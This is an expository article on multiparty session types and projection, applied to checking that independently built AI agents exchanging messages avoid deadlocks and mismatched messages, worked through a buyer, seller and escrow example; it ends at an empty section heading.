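# Multiparty session types and the safe connection of independently built AI agents

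## How agents that exchange messages can get stuck

Multiparty session types are a method from programming-language theory for describing and checking the messages that several programs exchange. A designer writes the whole exchange as a global type, which lists who sends what to whom, in what order, and who makes each choice. A mechanical procedure called projection then derives each participant's part from the global type. As long as every participant keeps to its part, none receives a message it cannot handle, and they never all get stuck waiting for one another.

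The original method assumes that a team of programmers writes the participants' code and checks each program against the shared design. Here, an AI agent is a program, often built around a language model, that sends and receives messages and acts on a user's behalf. AI agents are often built without such a team, and two that meet over a network may come from developers who have never spoken and who keep the agents' workings private. How far the guarantee applies to such agents depends on what anyone must know about each agent beforehand and on which failures the guarantee covers.

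Suppose one firm's agent buys goods from another firm's agent. The buyer pays only after it receives a receipt, and the seller issues a receipt only after it receives the payment. Each rule is sensible on its own, and each agent may have passed all its developer's tests with a test partner that happened to send its message first. When the two agents are connected, they deadlock, meaning that each waits for a message the other will never send.

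*Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008), which introduced the method, counts synchronisation bugs among the most common bugs in programs that communicate. In a synchronisation bug, a program fails to handle a particular message, or fails to send one at the right moment, and nobody notices before the programs run. In the experiments behind *Semi-Automated Adaptation of Service Interactions* (2007), many real-world web services that had been built separately could deadlock when they interacted. Testing does not catch these bugs reliably, because messages take varying amounts of time to arrive. In *Decision Problems for Global Protocol Specifications*, Li (2025) notes that every moment at which two processes can both send a message doubles the space in which a bug may occur.

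### Machines, channels and configurations

Describing these failures precisely requires a model of the messages alone. A role is a named position in a protocol, such as buyer or seller, which some agent fills. A session is one run of a protocol among a fixed set of roles. Each role has a separate FIFO (first in, first out) channel to every other role, which is a queue that delivers messages in the order they were sent. A sender never has to wait. A receiver can take only the message at the head of the queue.

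The behaviour of each role is a communicating finite-state machine, or CFSM, a model that Li traces to Brand and Zafiropulo in 1983. Deniélou and Yoshida (2013), in *Multiparty Compatibility in Communicating Automata*, define it as a tuple M = (Q, C, q₀, A, δ), with a finite set Q of states, a set C of channels, an initial state q₀, a finite alphabet A of messages and a finite set δ of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another and carries one action. The action BS!pay means that B sends the message "pay" to S, and BS?pay means that S takes "pay" off the channel from B. A receiving state has only receiving actions leading out of it, and a final state has no way out. The two agents with the receipt and the payment look like this:

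```
buyer:   SB?receipt   then   BS!payment
seller:  BS?payment   then   SB!receipt
```

A configuration consists of the state of every machine and the contents of every channel at one moment. In the initial configuration, every machine is in its initial state and every channel is empty. A send moves the sender to its next state and adds the message to the end of the channel's queue. A receive moves the receiver to its next state and removes the message from the front. A configuration is reachable if some sequence of these steps leads to it from the initial configuration. It is final if every machine is in a final state and every channel is empty. For the buyer and seller above, only the initial configuration is reachable, because both machines are in receiving states and there is nothing to receive.

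The channels preserve message order only between one sender and one receiver. Honda and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two buyers who pool their money for an expensive book. The second buyer expects a quote from the seller and the amount the first buyer will contribute, and either can arrive first. If both went into a single queue, the second buyer could mistake one number for the other.

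### Deadlocks, orphan messages and unspecified receptions

Deniélou and Yoshida call a configuration a deadlock if it is not final, every channel is empty and every machine is in a receiving state. This happens when a buyer waits for a receipt before paying and the seller waits for the payment before sending the receipt.

In an orphan-message configuration, every machine has reached a final state and some channel still holds a message, which nobody will ever read. A buyer whose program adds a note that the seller's program does not expect produces one:

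```
buyer:   BS!order   then   BS!note
seller:  BS?order
```

The seller takes the order and stops, leaving the note in the queue as an orphan. Orphans can't occur when sending and receiving happen as a single event, because no message is ever in transit. *Realisability and Complementability of Multiparty Session Types* (2025) therefore treats all such runs as free of orphans by definition.

An unspecified reception blocks a role that does have a message waiting. The role is in a receiving state, and on every channel it could read from, the message at the head is one that this state cannot accept:

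```
buyer:   BS!cancel
seller:  BS?order   or   BS?question
```

The words "every channel" matter because a role that listens to two senders, and can't read the message from one, may still receive a usable message from the other, even if nothing has arrived from it yet.

Communication safety means that neither orphan messages nor unspecified receptions can occur. A message's content can violate it, as can its label. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (Yoshida and van Glabbeek, 2026) gives an example in which one role sends an integer and the other accepts only a natural number under the same label. This is unsafe because the integer might be negative. A safe session can still deadlock. When the buyer waits for the seller's receipt and the seller waits for the buyer's payment, the session is safe because neither sends anything.

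No algorithm can decide for arbitrary CFSMs whether such configurations are reachable. The queues can grow without limit, so there can be infinitely many configurations. Deniélou and Yoshida note that the question becomes decidable when the queues have a maximum length, because for any fixed bound k, the set of configurations that a session can reach with at most k messages in each channel is finite and computable.

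### The buyer, the seller and the escrow agent

The running example is a slightly larger protocol. A buyer B wants something from a seller S, and an escrow agent E, a neutral third party, handles the money.

```
B → S:  ask
S → B:  offer, or none
    after offer:            B → S:  accept, or reject
    after accept:           B → E:  pay,   then   E → S:  paid
    after reject or none:   B → E:  cancel
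```

A successful purchase takes five messages, a rejected offer takes four, and an enquiry about something the seller does not have takes three. The protocol has no loops, so one can list its configurations by hand. There are exactly twenty if the buyer's machine sends "cancel" from the same state after "reject" and after "none". One is final, and in each of the other nineteen some role can take a step. In one of those nineteen, E's "paid" is waiting for the seller while B's earlier "accept" is still unread. This is harmless because the two messages are in different channels and the seller's machine reads the one from B first.

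The message "cancel" is needed even though no money moves after a rejection, because E cannot see the messages between B and S. Without "cancel", B and S would finish their business and E would keep waiting for a payment.

### One role stuck for ever

Whether the stranded escrow agent is in a deadlock depends on the definition. Deniélou and Yoshida require all the machines to be waiting, so this case does not count, because B and S have stopped. *Global Types for Open Systems* (Barbanera, de'Liguoro and Hennicker, 2018) uses the same definition and notes that others use weaker ones. For Li, a deadlock is any configuration that is not final and allows no further step. That includes the stranded escrow agent, as well as an orphan message left behind after every machine has stopped. *On Composing Communicating Systems* (Barbanera, Lanese and Tuosto, 2022) requires that no step is possible and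 that at least one role still has something to do. The wider sense is more useful for agents from different firms, since it makes little difference to the escrow firm whether the other two agents have finished or are also stuck. From here on, "deadlock" means that the session is unfinished and no role can act, because each role with something left to do is waiting for a message that will never come.

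A role can also be stuck while the others carry on. Barbanera, Lanese and Tuosto call a role locked when it still has actions to perform but no continuation of the session involves it. If B and S haggled forever under a protocol that gave them no way to stop, E would be locked, but the session would not be deadlocked. A system without locks has no deadlocks, but the reverse does not hold.

The same paper shows how easily one firm can introduce such a fault without its customers noticing. A client sends a request to a server, which replies with an answer or with "unknown". Later the server gets help from a second server, which sends any answer it has straight to the client and otherwise returns "unknown" to the first server, which passes it on. The client's program doesn't change, and the client still gets its reply. But whenever the second server answers the client directly, the first server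 keeps waiting for a message from the second.

Liveness excludes all of these cases. *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that requires every message sent to be eventually received and every process waiting for a message to eventually receive one. For the escrow protocol, liveness follows from the absence of deadlock, because every run is finite and a run that cannot deadlock must end with all machines finished and all channels empty.

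When a protocol contains a loop, whether it counts as live depends on how liveness is defined and which runs are considered fair. In an example from *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023), a buyer repeatedly tells a seller either "add", to put another item in the cart, or "pay". After "pay", the seller tells a carrier to ship. The carrier gets its message only if the buyer eventually pays, and the protocol allows the buyer to add items for ever. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* excludes that endless run as unfair because it assumes that a session which can always terminate eventually will. Yoshida and van Glabbeek analyse three roles with the same pattern of messages and reach the opposite conclusion. They make a weaker fairness assumption, that if two roles are both ready to communicate with each other, they eventually do. A buyer and seller who exchange "add" for ever satisfy this assumption,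 so the third role can wait for ever and the protocol is not live. Deniélou and Yoshida use "liveness" for a different property, that a final configuration can be reached from every reachable one. The shopping protocol has this property because the buyer can always still pay.

So whether the protocol is live depends on what one assumes about the buyer. Within a single firm, it may be reasonable to assume that the buyer's program eventually pays. A carrier dealing with a stranger's agent has no evidence for that, so it is safer to base a guarantee on the weaker assumption, which is only that partners who are ready to communicate get to do so.

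### From two parties to many

Session types began with conversations between two parties. Honda (1993), in *Types for Dyadic Interaction*, built types out of sending, receiving, sequencing and branching, and gave each type a co-type that describes the matching behaviour of the partner. In the later notation of Honda and colleagues, a buyer of books might have the type

```
!string; ?int; ⊕{ ok: !string; ?date; end,  quit: end }
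```

The buyer sends a title, receives a price, and then chooses "ok" or "quit". After "ok" it sends an address and receives a delivery date, and after "quit" the session ends. The seller's type has a receive wherever the buyer's has a send, and a send wherever the buyer's has a receive. Where the buyer chooses, the seller must accept either option. This relation is called duality, and for two parties, checking duality is enough. The check catches the opening deadlock before anything runs. The buyer's type in that case is ?receipt; !payment, so the seller's should be !receipt; ?payment. The check fails because the seller's type is actually ?payment; !receipt.

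With three parties, there is no single opposite to compare with. Honda and colleagues considered splitting the two-buyer purchase into three separate two-party sessions and found that the types then lose essential information about order. Each pair's messages can be in the right order, but no type records that the first buyer must know the price before naming a contribution. Members of a web services working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, had repeatedly asked for a theory that covers such cases. In 2008, Honda and colleagues introduced the global type and used it to prove communication safety, progress (no deadlock within a single session) and fidelity (the messages follow the declared scenario).

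### What one firm can know about another's agent

Someone has to establish that the participants satisfy the premises of these theorems. Three situations call for different methods, depending on what that person can see of each agent.

If the agents' code is open to inspection, a type checker can compare each program with its local type, which sets out the sends and receives for that agent's role in the protocol. The checker must simplify the program first. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that communication safety is undecidable for programs in general, and works instead with types that leave out the data. In one of its examples, a worker updates a counter that can grow without limit, and the worker's next move depends on the count. The types drop the count and treat each test on it as an open choice. The resulting finite model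 is still enough to show that the session avoids deadlock with a probability of at least 9/14, about 0.64, under every fair order of events.

A firm may instead keep its code private and publish a description of how its agent behaves. Such descriptions are common, and Deniélou and Yoshida observe that existing service interfaces usually supply them in a form close to a CFSM. If there is a global type, one can compare each description with the part that projection assigns to that role. If there is none, one can check the descriptions together, which takes more computation. *Top-down = Bottom-up* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026) reports that projection and the comparison of types take time polynomial in the size of the types. Checking a set of local types directly is PSPACE-complete when each send and receive is a single event, so all known algorithms can take exponential time, and it is undecidable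 when messages wait in queues. With either method, the result applies to the agents themselves only given conformance, which means that each agent's visible sends and receives follow its local type. Publishing a description does not prove conformance.

In the third situation, an outsider has only the messages. *Robust Web Services via Interaction Contracts* (Lomet, 2005) describes a milder form of this for web services, where firms hide everything except the message protocol and resist making their systems depend on one another. Lomet proposed a contract that each service pledges on its own, in effect a published description backed by a promise. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents from different developers, likewise lets agents work together without access to each other's internals. An observer can compare each message with a protocol as it passes. A deadlock is much harder to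 observe because it produces no messages. From outside, the buyer waiting for a receipt and the seller waiting for a payment look like two agents that are slow to reply.

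## From one global protocol to each agent's part

Projection needs only a global type and the name of a role, and it returns that role's local type or reports that the role has none. Firms that have agreed on a global type can therefore each compute their own agent's part before anyone has written an agent, and without showing one another any code. They do have to agree in advance on every role, message and choice. They also have to agree on which projection to use, because different projections accept different protocols.

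### Global and local types

Masters and Yoshida (2026), in *What Is a Good Projection?*, define global types G and local types T by a short grammar:

```
G ::=  p → q: { m₁(B₁). G₁, …, mₙ(Bₙ). Gₙ }    p sends q one of these labels
    |  μt. G   |   t                           start of a loop, jump back to it
    |  end                                     the protocol is over
    |  G ∥ G′                                  two separate protocols side by side

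T ::=  q ⊕ { m₁(B₁). T₁, …, mₙ(Bₙ). Tₙ }       send q one of these labels
    |  p & { m₁(B₁). T₁, …, mₙ(Bₙ). Tₙ }       receive one of these labels from p
    |  μt. T   |   t   |   end
```

In an exchange, p picks a label and sends it to q with data of the type in brackets, such as an integer. The protocol then continues with the branch for that label. The labels in one exchange must all differ so that q can tell which branch p picked. A loop must contain at least one exchange before it jumps back. The protocols on the two sides of ∥ share no roles. In a local type, ⊕ marks a choice the role makes, and & marks a choice its partner makes.

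With the data left out, the escrow protocol between buyer B, seller S and escrow agent E is the following global type:

```
G =  B → S: ask.
     S → B: { offer. B → S: { accept. B → E: pay. E → S: paid. end,
                              reject. B → E: cancel. end },
              none.  B → E: cancel. end }
```

Each arrow stands for both the sending and the receipt of a message. When messages travel through queues, the receipt may come much later, and other roles may act in between. The global type fixes the order of two messages only where one role can enforce it, by waiting for the first before sending the second.

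### The rules of projection

Write G ↾ r for the projection of G onto role r. Masters and Yoshida give the rules, as do Ribeiro, Proença and Florido (2025), in *CoMPSeT*, with small differences. Without the rule for ∥, which the escrow protocol does not need, they are:

```
(r → q: { mᵢ. Gᵢ }) ↾ r   =   q ⊕ { mᵢ. (Gᵢ ↾ r) }
(p → r: { mᵢ. Gᵢ }) ↾ r   =   p & { mᵢ. (Gᵢ ↾ r) }
(p → q: { mᵢ. Gᵢ }) ↾ r   =   merge of all the Gᵢ ↾ r     (r is neither p nor q)
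(μt. G) ↾ r               =   μt. (G ↾ r) if r takes part in G, otherwise end
t ↾ r = t                     end ↾ r = end
```

An exchange that role r sends becomes a send in r's part, and one that r receives becomes a receive. An exchange between two other roles disappears from r's part. If that exchange has several branches, the merge operation must combine r's behaviour in all of them into one local type.

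The buyer, B, takes part in every exchange except "paid", so its local type is nearly a copy of the global type. B sends "ask", which gives S ⊕ ask, and receives the seller's reply, which gives S & {offer, none}. After an offer, B chooses between "accept" and "reject", and then sends a message to E.

```
G ↾ B  =  S ⊕ ask.
          S & { offer. S ⊕ { accept. E ⊕ pay. end,
                             reject. E ⊕ cancel. end },
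                none.  E ⊕ cancel. end }
```

The seller's part reverses the direction of each message between S and B. It omits "pay" and "cancel", which pass between B and E. After "accept", S next waits for "paid" from E, and after "reject" or "none" it has nothing left to do.

```
G ↾ S  =  B & ask.
          B ⊕ { offer. B & { accept. E & paid. end,
                             reject. end },
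                none.  end }
```

### Merging the branches that a role cannot see

The escrow agent sees neither the seller's reply nor the buyer's answer. Projection gives it three separate behaviours, one for each way the conversation between B and S can go:

```
offer, then accept:    B & pay. S ⊕ paid. end
offer, then reject:    B & cancel. end
none:                  B & cancel. end
```

The simplest version of merge, plain merge, is defined only if all the behaviours are identical, so that the role doesn't need to know which branch it is in. The three behaviours above differ, so under plain merge the escrow protocol has no projection onto E.

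The original 2008 paper used plain merge. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)* (2025) notes that few global types pass it. Many later papers adopted full merge, which accepts many more, but plain merge is still used. Of the four systems of multiparty session types that Ribeiro and colleagues compare, three use only plain merge, including one from 2022.

Full merge works through the behaviours from the front, with a rule for each form:

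- "end" merges only with "end", and a jump t only with the same t.
- Loops merge if their bodies do.
- Receives merge if they are from the same sender. The result accepts every label that any of them accepts. Where two of them share a label, what follows that label must merge too.
- Sends merge if they go to the same receiver and offer exactly the same labels, and what follows each label merges.

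Any other combination is undefined. For E, one first merges the branches of the buyer's choice. Both begin with a receive from B, with different labels, so the result accepts both labels. One then merges this with the behaviour after "none". The label "cancel" occurs on both sides, and "end" follows it on both sides, so nothing changes:

```
G ↾ E  =  B & { pay. S ⊕ paid. end,
                cancel. end }
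```

E learns the outcome from the message it receives. It can't tell whether an offer was rejected or the item was never in stock, but it doesn't need to, because it does the same thing in both cases.

Full merge allows more variation in receives than in sends because a role can prepare for several messages and act on whichever arrives, whereas a sender must choose which message to send. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) gives a small example in which an arbiter picks one of two candidates as leader and tells only the winner. If the protocol then requires the loser to send the winner a message conceding defeat, no program can follow it, because the loser cannot know that it lost. The protocol works if the winner informs the loser.

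### The escrow protocol without "cancel"

Suppose a designer leaves out both "cancel" messages:

```
G′ =  B → S: ask.
      S → B: { offer. B → S: { accept. B → E: pay. E → S: paid. end,
                               reject. end },
               none.  end }
```

The buyer's and the seller's projections still exist. Projecting onto E now requires merging "B & pay. S ⊕ paid. end" with "end". Only the first is a receive, so the merge is undefined and projection fails before anyone has built an agent.

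If the firms ignored the failure and ran the protocol anyway, they would have to give E some program. The obvious one waits for "pay" and then sends "paid". Consider a run in which the item is out of stock:

```
1.  B sends ask, and S takes it.
2.  S sends none, and B takes it.
3.  B and S have finished. Every channel is empty. E waits for pay.
```

A programmer might try to avoid this by having E stop at once, but then, if the sale goes ahead, B sends "pay" and finishes, nobody takes "pay" out of the queue, and S waits for a "paid" that never comes. To repair the protocol, the designer has to put "cancel" back, although some projections add such control messages automatically.

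Castagna, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Padovani (2012), in *On Global Types and Multi-Party Sessions*, sort unimplementable protocols by the severity of their flaws. The mildest flaw is an order that no role can enforce, such as "p writes to q, and after that r writes to s", when r never receives a message from p or q. A more serious flaw is requiring a role to act differently depending on a choice it has not been told about, like the loser in the leader election. The worst flaw is a choice that no role makes, such as "either p writes to q or q writes to p".

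This classification assumes no covert channels, meaning the roles exchange no messages outside the protocol. The assumption matters when firms connect their agents. If the loser could look up the result on a web page, the leader election would work in practice, but the theory would still reject it until someone added the lookup to the global type.

### Projections that were wrong

Rejecting flawed protocols is useful only if the protocols that pass are sound. Masters and Yoshida found that some are not. They examined twelve projections from the literature, proved eight correct and showed that the other four are incorrect.

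The four incorrect ones use merges that lie between plain and full. One kind combines different sets of labels only at the first receive. It can combine "pay" with "cancel", but it can't combine "hello, then pay" with "hello, then cancel", because the difference comes one step later. These merges are stricter than full merge, but they still cause problems while a session runs.

The proof that a session never gets stuck shows that, after each message, what is left of every role's program still matches what is left of the global type. With these merges, a global type can have a projection at the start and lose it after a legal message between other roles. Masters and Yoshida construct such a protocol with five roles. One role has two possible futures, which are identical at first because each allows both labels. A choice between two other roles then leaves each future with a different single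 label, and the merge no longer accepts them. The proof fails at that point, so it no longer guarantees that the session never gets stuck. Replacing the merge with full merge fixes the problem in all four papers.

To prevent such mistakes, Masters and Yoshida state general conditions for a good projection. When the global type takes a step, the sender's and the receiver's local types must be able to take the same step, and the rest of the global type must still have a projection. Whenever one role is ready to send to another that is ready to receive from it, the global type must allow that message. A role absent from the global type must have nothing to do. Any projection that meets these conditions gives communication safety and freedom from deadlock, provided that each program matches its local type, which type checking must establish. The result holds both when sender and receiver act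 at the same moment and when messages wait in ordered queues.

Liveness is a separate property, and whether a projection guarantees it depends on how the projection treats loops. In the shopping protocol from *Concerto Grosso for Sessions*, a buyer can keep adding items forever while a carrier waits for the order to ship. The rules above reject this protocol because projecting it onto the carrier requires merging the jump t with a receive, which is undefined. Coinductive projections treat a loop and its unrolled form as the same, and they give the carrier the local type "S & ship. end". The session is then free of deadlock, but the carrier may wait forever for its message.

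Masters and Yoshida prove that every global type that passes the older rules is balanced, meaning that at every point there is a limit on how many exchanges can happen before each remaining role's next turn. Balance implies liveness, and the time to check it grows only with the size of the type multiplied by the number of roles. A carrier's firm that deals with unknown buyers would want this check even if its partners prefer a more permissive projection.

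### Protocols that work and still fail projection

A projection is sound if every protocol it accepts has a correct implementation, and complete if it accepts every protocol that has one. The projection above is sound but incomplete. It goes through the global type from front to back and gives each local type the same structure, so it rejects some implementable protocols whose local types need a different structure.

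The standard example is a guessing game. P tells Q whether to send R an odd or an even number of messages. Q sends them, followed by "stop", and R must answer which it was. Nobody tells R directly, but R can count. One way to write the game is:

```
P → Q: { odd.  Q → R: tick. μt. Q → R: { tick. Q → R: tick. t,  stop. R → Q: odd. end },
         even. μt. Q → R: { tick. Q → R: tick. t,  stop. R → Q: even. end } }
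```

Full merge fails for R, because its behaviour begins with a receive in the "odd" branch and with a loop in the "even" branch. Masters and Yoshida show that the same game passes if the loop in the "odd" branch starts one message earlier:

```
P → Q: { odd.  μt. Q → R: tick. Q → R: { tick. t,  stop. R → Q: odd. end },
         even. μt. Q → R: { tick. Q → R: tick. t,  stop. R → Q: even. end } }
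```

Both branches now begin with a loop, and the merge gives R a local type that alternates between two states as it counts:

```
R's part:  μt. Q & { tick. Q & { tick. t,  stop. Q ⊕ odd. end },
                     stop. Q ⊕ even. end }
```

The two global types allow the same sequences of messages. A designer whose protocol fails projection may therefore only need to rewrite it, but can't tell from the failure message whether a projectable rewrite exists. Coinductive projection with full merge accepts both forms of the game but takes a lot of computing time. Masters and Yoshida call this method intractable and recommend coinductive projection with plain merge, which is fast. It lets one type-check the same programs, provided the checker also allows programs that accept more messages than their local type requires.

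The grammar excludes other workable protocols before the merge, because it allows only directed choice, in which all branches of a choice have the same sender and the same receiver. It cannot express the leader election in which the winner informs the loser, since the arbiter's message goes to a different candidate in each branch.

### Projection with automata

*Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata* describes a sound and complete projection that also covers choices like the arbiter's. It allows sender-driven choice, where the only restriction is that each choice has a single sender, who may write to different receivers in different branches. The network must deliver every message, and each pair of roles must have its own FIFO channel in each direction.

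The method first builds a candidate machine for each role and then checks whether the candidates work, two tasks that merge handles together. To build the candidates, it turns the global type into a finite automaton whose states are positions in the protocol and whose transitions are exchanges. For each role, it then erases every exchange in which that role takes no part. The role can't distinguish between positions separated only by erased exchanges, so the standard subset construction for automata groups them. Each state of the resulting machine is the set of positions where the protocol might be, as far as the role can tell.

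The escrow agent's machine has three states:

```
start:       { before ask, before the seller's reply, before the buyer's answer,
               before pay, before cancel }
after pay:   { before paid }
finished:    { end }

start      –– BE?pay    –→  after pay
start      –– BE?cancel –→  finished
after pay  –– ES!paid   –→  finished
```

This is the same behaviour that full merge produced, but the construction doesn't compare branches. In the guessing game, it derives R's alternation between odd and even however the designer wrote the loop.

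The construction always returns machines, even for a protocol that nobody can implement, so two conditions determine whether to accept them. One condition, Send Validity, applies when a role may be at any of several positions in the protocol. If the role can send a message from one of these positions, it must be able to send the same message from all of them, perhaps after exchanges between other roles. The loser in the leader election violates this condition because both candidates start in a state that includes positions where they must concede and positions where they must not.

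Receive Validity applies when a role can receive from two different senders and learns which branch was chosen from whichever message it takes. It requires that a message belonging to one branch cannot already be waiting when the other roles are following another branch. In the paper's example, a role receives the same message from two others, and the order of the messages is meant to show which branch they chose. Messages from different senders travel in different channels, so either can arrive first in either branch, and the receiver cannot tell the branch from the order. The protocol becomes implementable if, in each branch, the later sender must wait for a message from the receiver before sending its own.

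The paper proves that a global type is implementable exactly when both conditions hold for every role. A global type is implementable if some set of machines produces precisely the message sequences it describes and never deadlocks. If a condition fails, the proof also gives the designer a faulty run to inspect, which an undefined merge does not.

Checking the conditions is in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the protocol, while the time may grow exponentially. The paper withdraws an earlier version's claim that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, because the proof contained an error. It still shows that the machines can be exponentially large. In its example, one role receives a long string of a's and b's and must then return the letter that came k places from the end. The role has to remember the last k letters at all times, which takes at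 least 2ᵏ states.

Ordinary protocols are much easier to project. The prototype, about 700 lines of Python, projected every implementable protocol in the paper's collection, usually within a few milliseconds. The slowest, a logging protocol with thirteen roles, took 71.5 milliseconds. An earlier projection by Majumdar and colleagues failed on four of these protocols.

### When waiting counts as finishing

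The complete method accepts the escrow protocol without "cancel". E's starting state then includes the end of the protocol among its possible positions, and the construction marks every such state as final. E can still receive "pay" in its starting state. The run in which B and S stop after "none" therefore counts as complete, not as a deadlock.

E behaves the same way in both cases, waiting for a payment that will never come. Classical projection rejects the protocol because a local type can finish only with "end", so a role that is still listening has not finished. The automaton allows a state to be both finished and listening, and the paper gives a small protocol of this kind that local types cannot express.

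The right answer depends on the escrow firm. If its service does nothing until a payment arrives, it can leave the session open without harm. But if it has reserved staff or credit for the sale, it needs to know when to release them, and being "deadlock-free" in the automata sense doesn't guarantee that it will find out. The stricter reading is safer for independently built agents, because the firm that designs the protocol may not know what resources the other firms' agents hold while they wait.

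### Data, wider protocols and other networks

The projections described so far use only labels, but many protocols also depend on data. Li extends the implementability question to protocols that store values and attach conditions to messages. Such protocols can have infinitely many states. In Li's main example, two bidders split the price of a book, which the seller tells only to the first bidder. The bidders then exchange increasing offers until the sum covers the price or the second bidder quits. If they succeed, the first bidder tells the seller.

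If the second bidder has to report success instead, the protocol can no longer be implemented. Its labels cause no problem, but the second bidder never learns the price and so can't know when the offers are high enough. The escrow protocol could have the same fault. If E may send "paid" only when the payment equals the agreed price, then somebody has to tell E the price, and a check of the labels alone won't show if that step is missing.

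Li also used Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof, to formalise the exact conditions under which such protocols can be implemented. This checking is valuable because published projections have contained errors. The tool Sprout applies the theory automatically, but it can time out without an answer.

Stutz and D'Osualdo also widen the range of protocols that can be described. In a global type, each receipt directly follows its send, so it cannot require two agents to send each other messages before either reads. Their protocol state machines list sends and receipts as separate events and set a fixed limit on how many messages the description can leave pending. The protocol includes every reordering that network delays could cause, so real queues can grow beyond that limit.

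Stutz and D'Osualdo give a sound and complete projection for the machines with sender-driven choice, which they call tame, and it also stays within PSPACE. They show that the restriction on choices is necessary, because if different branches of a choice may have different senders, no algorithm can decide whether a protocol has a projection, even for ordinary global types. A group of firms therefore has a practical reason to name one decision-maker at every branching point. Like the 2023 method, this one relies on reliable FIFO channels.

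Those channels are an assumption about the network, which the firms may not control. CoMPSeT, the browser tool of Ribeiro and colleagues, lets users run the same protocol with senders and receivers acting together, with an ordered queue for each pair, or with messages in no order at all. In one of its examples, an agent sends another two different tasks, and the tool reports that the system does not behave equivalently with and without ordered queues. Li's dissertation treats such differences in general, and includes a protocol that can be implemented with an ordered queue for each pair of roles but not on a network without order.

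The escrow protocol doesn't need the ordering. B waits for the seller's reply between sending "ask" and "accept", so each channel holds at most one message at a time. The ordering would matter if a buyer sent two bids in a row under the same label, because without it the seller could mistake the older bid for the newer one.

None of these results covers a network that loses messages. If "cancel" never reaches E, then E is in the same position as if the designer had left the message out, even though the protocol passed every check.

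## Checking each agent's program separately

Once the firms have projected their protocol, each has a local type for its own agent and must show that the agent's program follows it. A type checker does this by comparing the program's text with the local type, without running the program or needing the other agents' programs. If the programs for all the roles pass and the firms meet a few other conditions, the whole session is free of deadlocks and mismatched messages.

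### The typing rules

The checker tries to derive a typing judgement, written Θ ⊢ P : T. It means that program P follows local type T, given the types of the variables listed in Θ. Prokić, Prokić and colleagues (2025), in *On Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types for Federated Learning*, give one rule for each way of building a program. For programs that deal with one partner at a time, and with Θ left out, the rules amount to this:

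```
stop  :  end

send m(v) to q; P  :  q ⊕ { m(B). T }         if v has type B, and P : T

receive from q { m₁(x₁): P₁, …, mₙ(xₙ): Pₙ }
      :  q & { m₁(B₁). T₁, …, mₙ(Bₙ). Tₙ }    if each Pᵢ : Tᵢ, given that xᵢ has type Bᵢ

if v then P else Q  :  T                      if v is true or false, P : T, and Q : T

μX. P  :  T                                   if P : T, given that X : T

P  :  T′                                      if P : T, and T ≤ T′
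```

In a conditional, both branches must follow the same type, because the checker does not determine which will run. For a loop, the checker assumes that the jump back, X, follows T, then checks that the body also follows T. The last rule uses subtyping, written ≤, which lets a program differ from its local type in harmless ways.

### A seller, line by line

Suppose that "ask" carries the name of an item and "offer" carries a price. The seller's local type in the escrow protocol, with a name for each part, is:

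```
T₀  =  B & ask(string). T₁
T₁  =  B ⊕ { offer(int). T₂,  none. end }
T₂  =  B & { accept. T₃,  reject. end }
T₃  =  E & paid. end
```

A short program for the seller might read:

```
1   receive ask(item) from B
2   if inStock(item) then
3       send offer(price(item)) to B
4       receive from B:
5           accept:  receive paid from E;  stop
6           reject:  stop
7   else
8       send none to B;  stop
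```

The checker starts with the whole program and T₀.

- On line 1, the program receives "ask" from B, as T₀ requires. The checker notes that `item` is a string, and the remaining lines must follow T₁.
- On line 2, `inStock(item)` must be true or false. Lines 3 to 6 and line 8 must each follow T₁.
- On line 3, the price must be an integer. The rule for sending gives the type B ⊕ { offer(int). T₂ }, which has one label where T₁ has two. Subtyping closes the gap, because a program may send fewer messages than its type allows.
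- On line 4, T₂ requires the program to handle "accept" and "reject", and it handles both.
- On line 5, the program must follow T₃. It receives "paid" from E and stops, and "stop" follows "end".
- On line 6, nothing remains to do, so the program may stop.
- On line 8, the program sends "none", the other label in T₁, and stops.

Small mistakes make the check fail. Without line 6, the program could not handle "reject". If line 5 stopped without waiting for "paid", the program would reach "stop" while its type was still T₃, but "stop" follows only the type "end".

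The check requires only that `inStock` return true or false, and the answer can come from a database or a language model. A seller therefore passes even if it wrongly reports every item as out of stock or asks an absurd price.

### Sending less and accepting more

If T ≤ T′, a program that follows T can safely take the place of one that should follow T′. The main rules are:

```
q ⊕ { some of the labels }         ≤   q ⊕ { all of the labels }
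q & { the labels, and others }     ≤   q & { the labels }
end                                ≤   end
```

What follows each shared label must also be in the relation. An agent may leave out some of its outputs because its partner is ready for any of them. At least one output must remain, so an agent can't fall silent where its type has a choice of messages. It may accept extra inputs because no partner that follows the protocol sends them. Similar rules apply to data. In the system of Keskin, Yoshida and van Glabbeek, an agent may accept every integer where its type requires only natural numbers, and may send only natural numbers where its type allows every integer.

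*Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2026) gives an example based on OAuth 2.0, a standard for authorising access to online services. In the protocol, a service sends a client "login" or "cancel", and the client then sends an authorisation server either a password or "quit". In the programs being checked, the service always sends "cancel", and the client also handles a third message, "fail", after which it would send "fatal" to the server. Neither "fail" nor "fatal" is in the protocol, but all three programs pass the check because the client sends "fatal" only after receiving "fail", which no service that follows the protocol sends.

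Subtyping also lets a firm upgrade its agent without involving its partners. Prokić and colleagues study federated learning, in which clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. They replace a client that can train one model with one that can train either of two. The new client's type is a subtype of the old client's type, so nobody has to verify the rest of the system again.

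Adding options for receiving messages can cause problems when a role listens to two senders at once. The usual grammar for local types does not allow this, but Prokić and colleagues do. In one of their examples, P has a message "a" waiting from Q and a message "b" waiting from R. P's program can take "a" and then "b", or it can take a different message, "c", from R. Since "c" never arrives, P takes "a", then "b", and the session ends properly. If P's developer adds the option of taking "b" first and then stopping, P may choose it and leave "a" unread forever.

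Prokić and colleagues exclude this case by counting the original session as unsafe, because P was listening to R and could not accept the message at the head of R's queue. Their condition is stricter than the usual definition of an unspecified reception, which requires P to be blocked on every channel it could read from. The type system of Stutz and D'Osualdo uses the usual definition, but does not let programs accept any extra messages.

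### Sending before receiving

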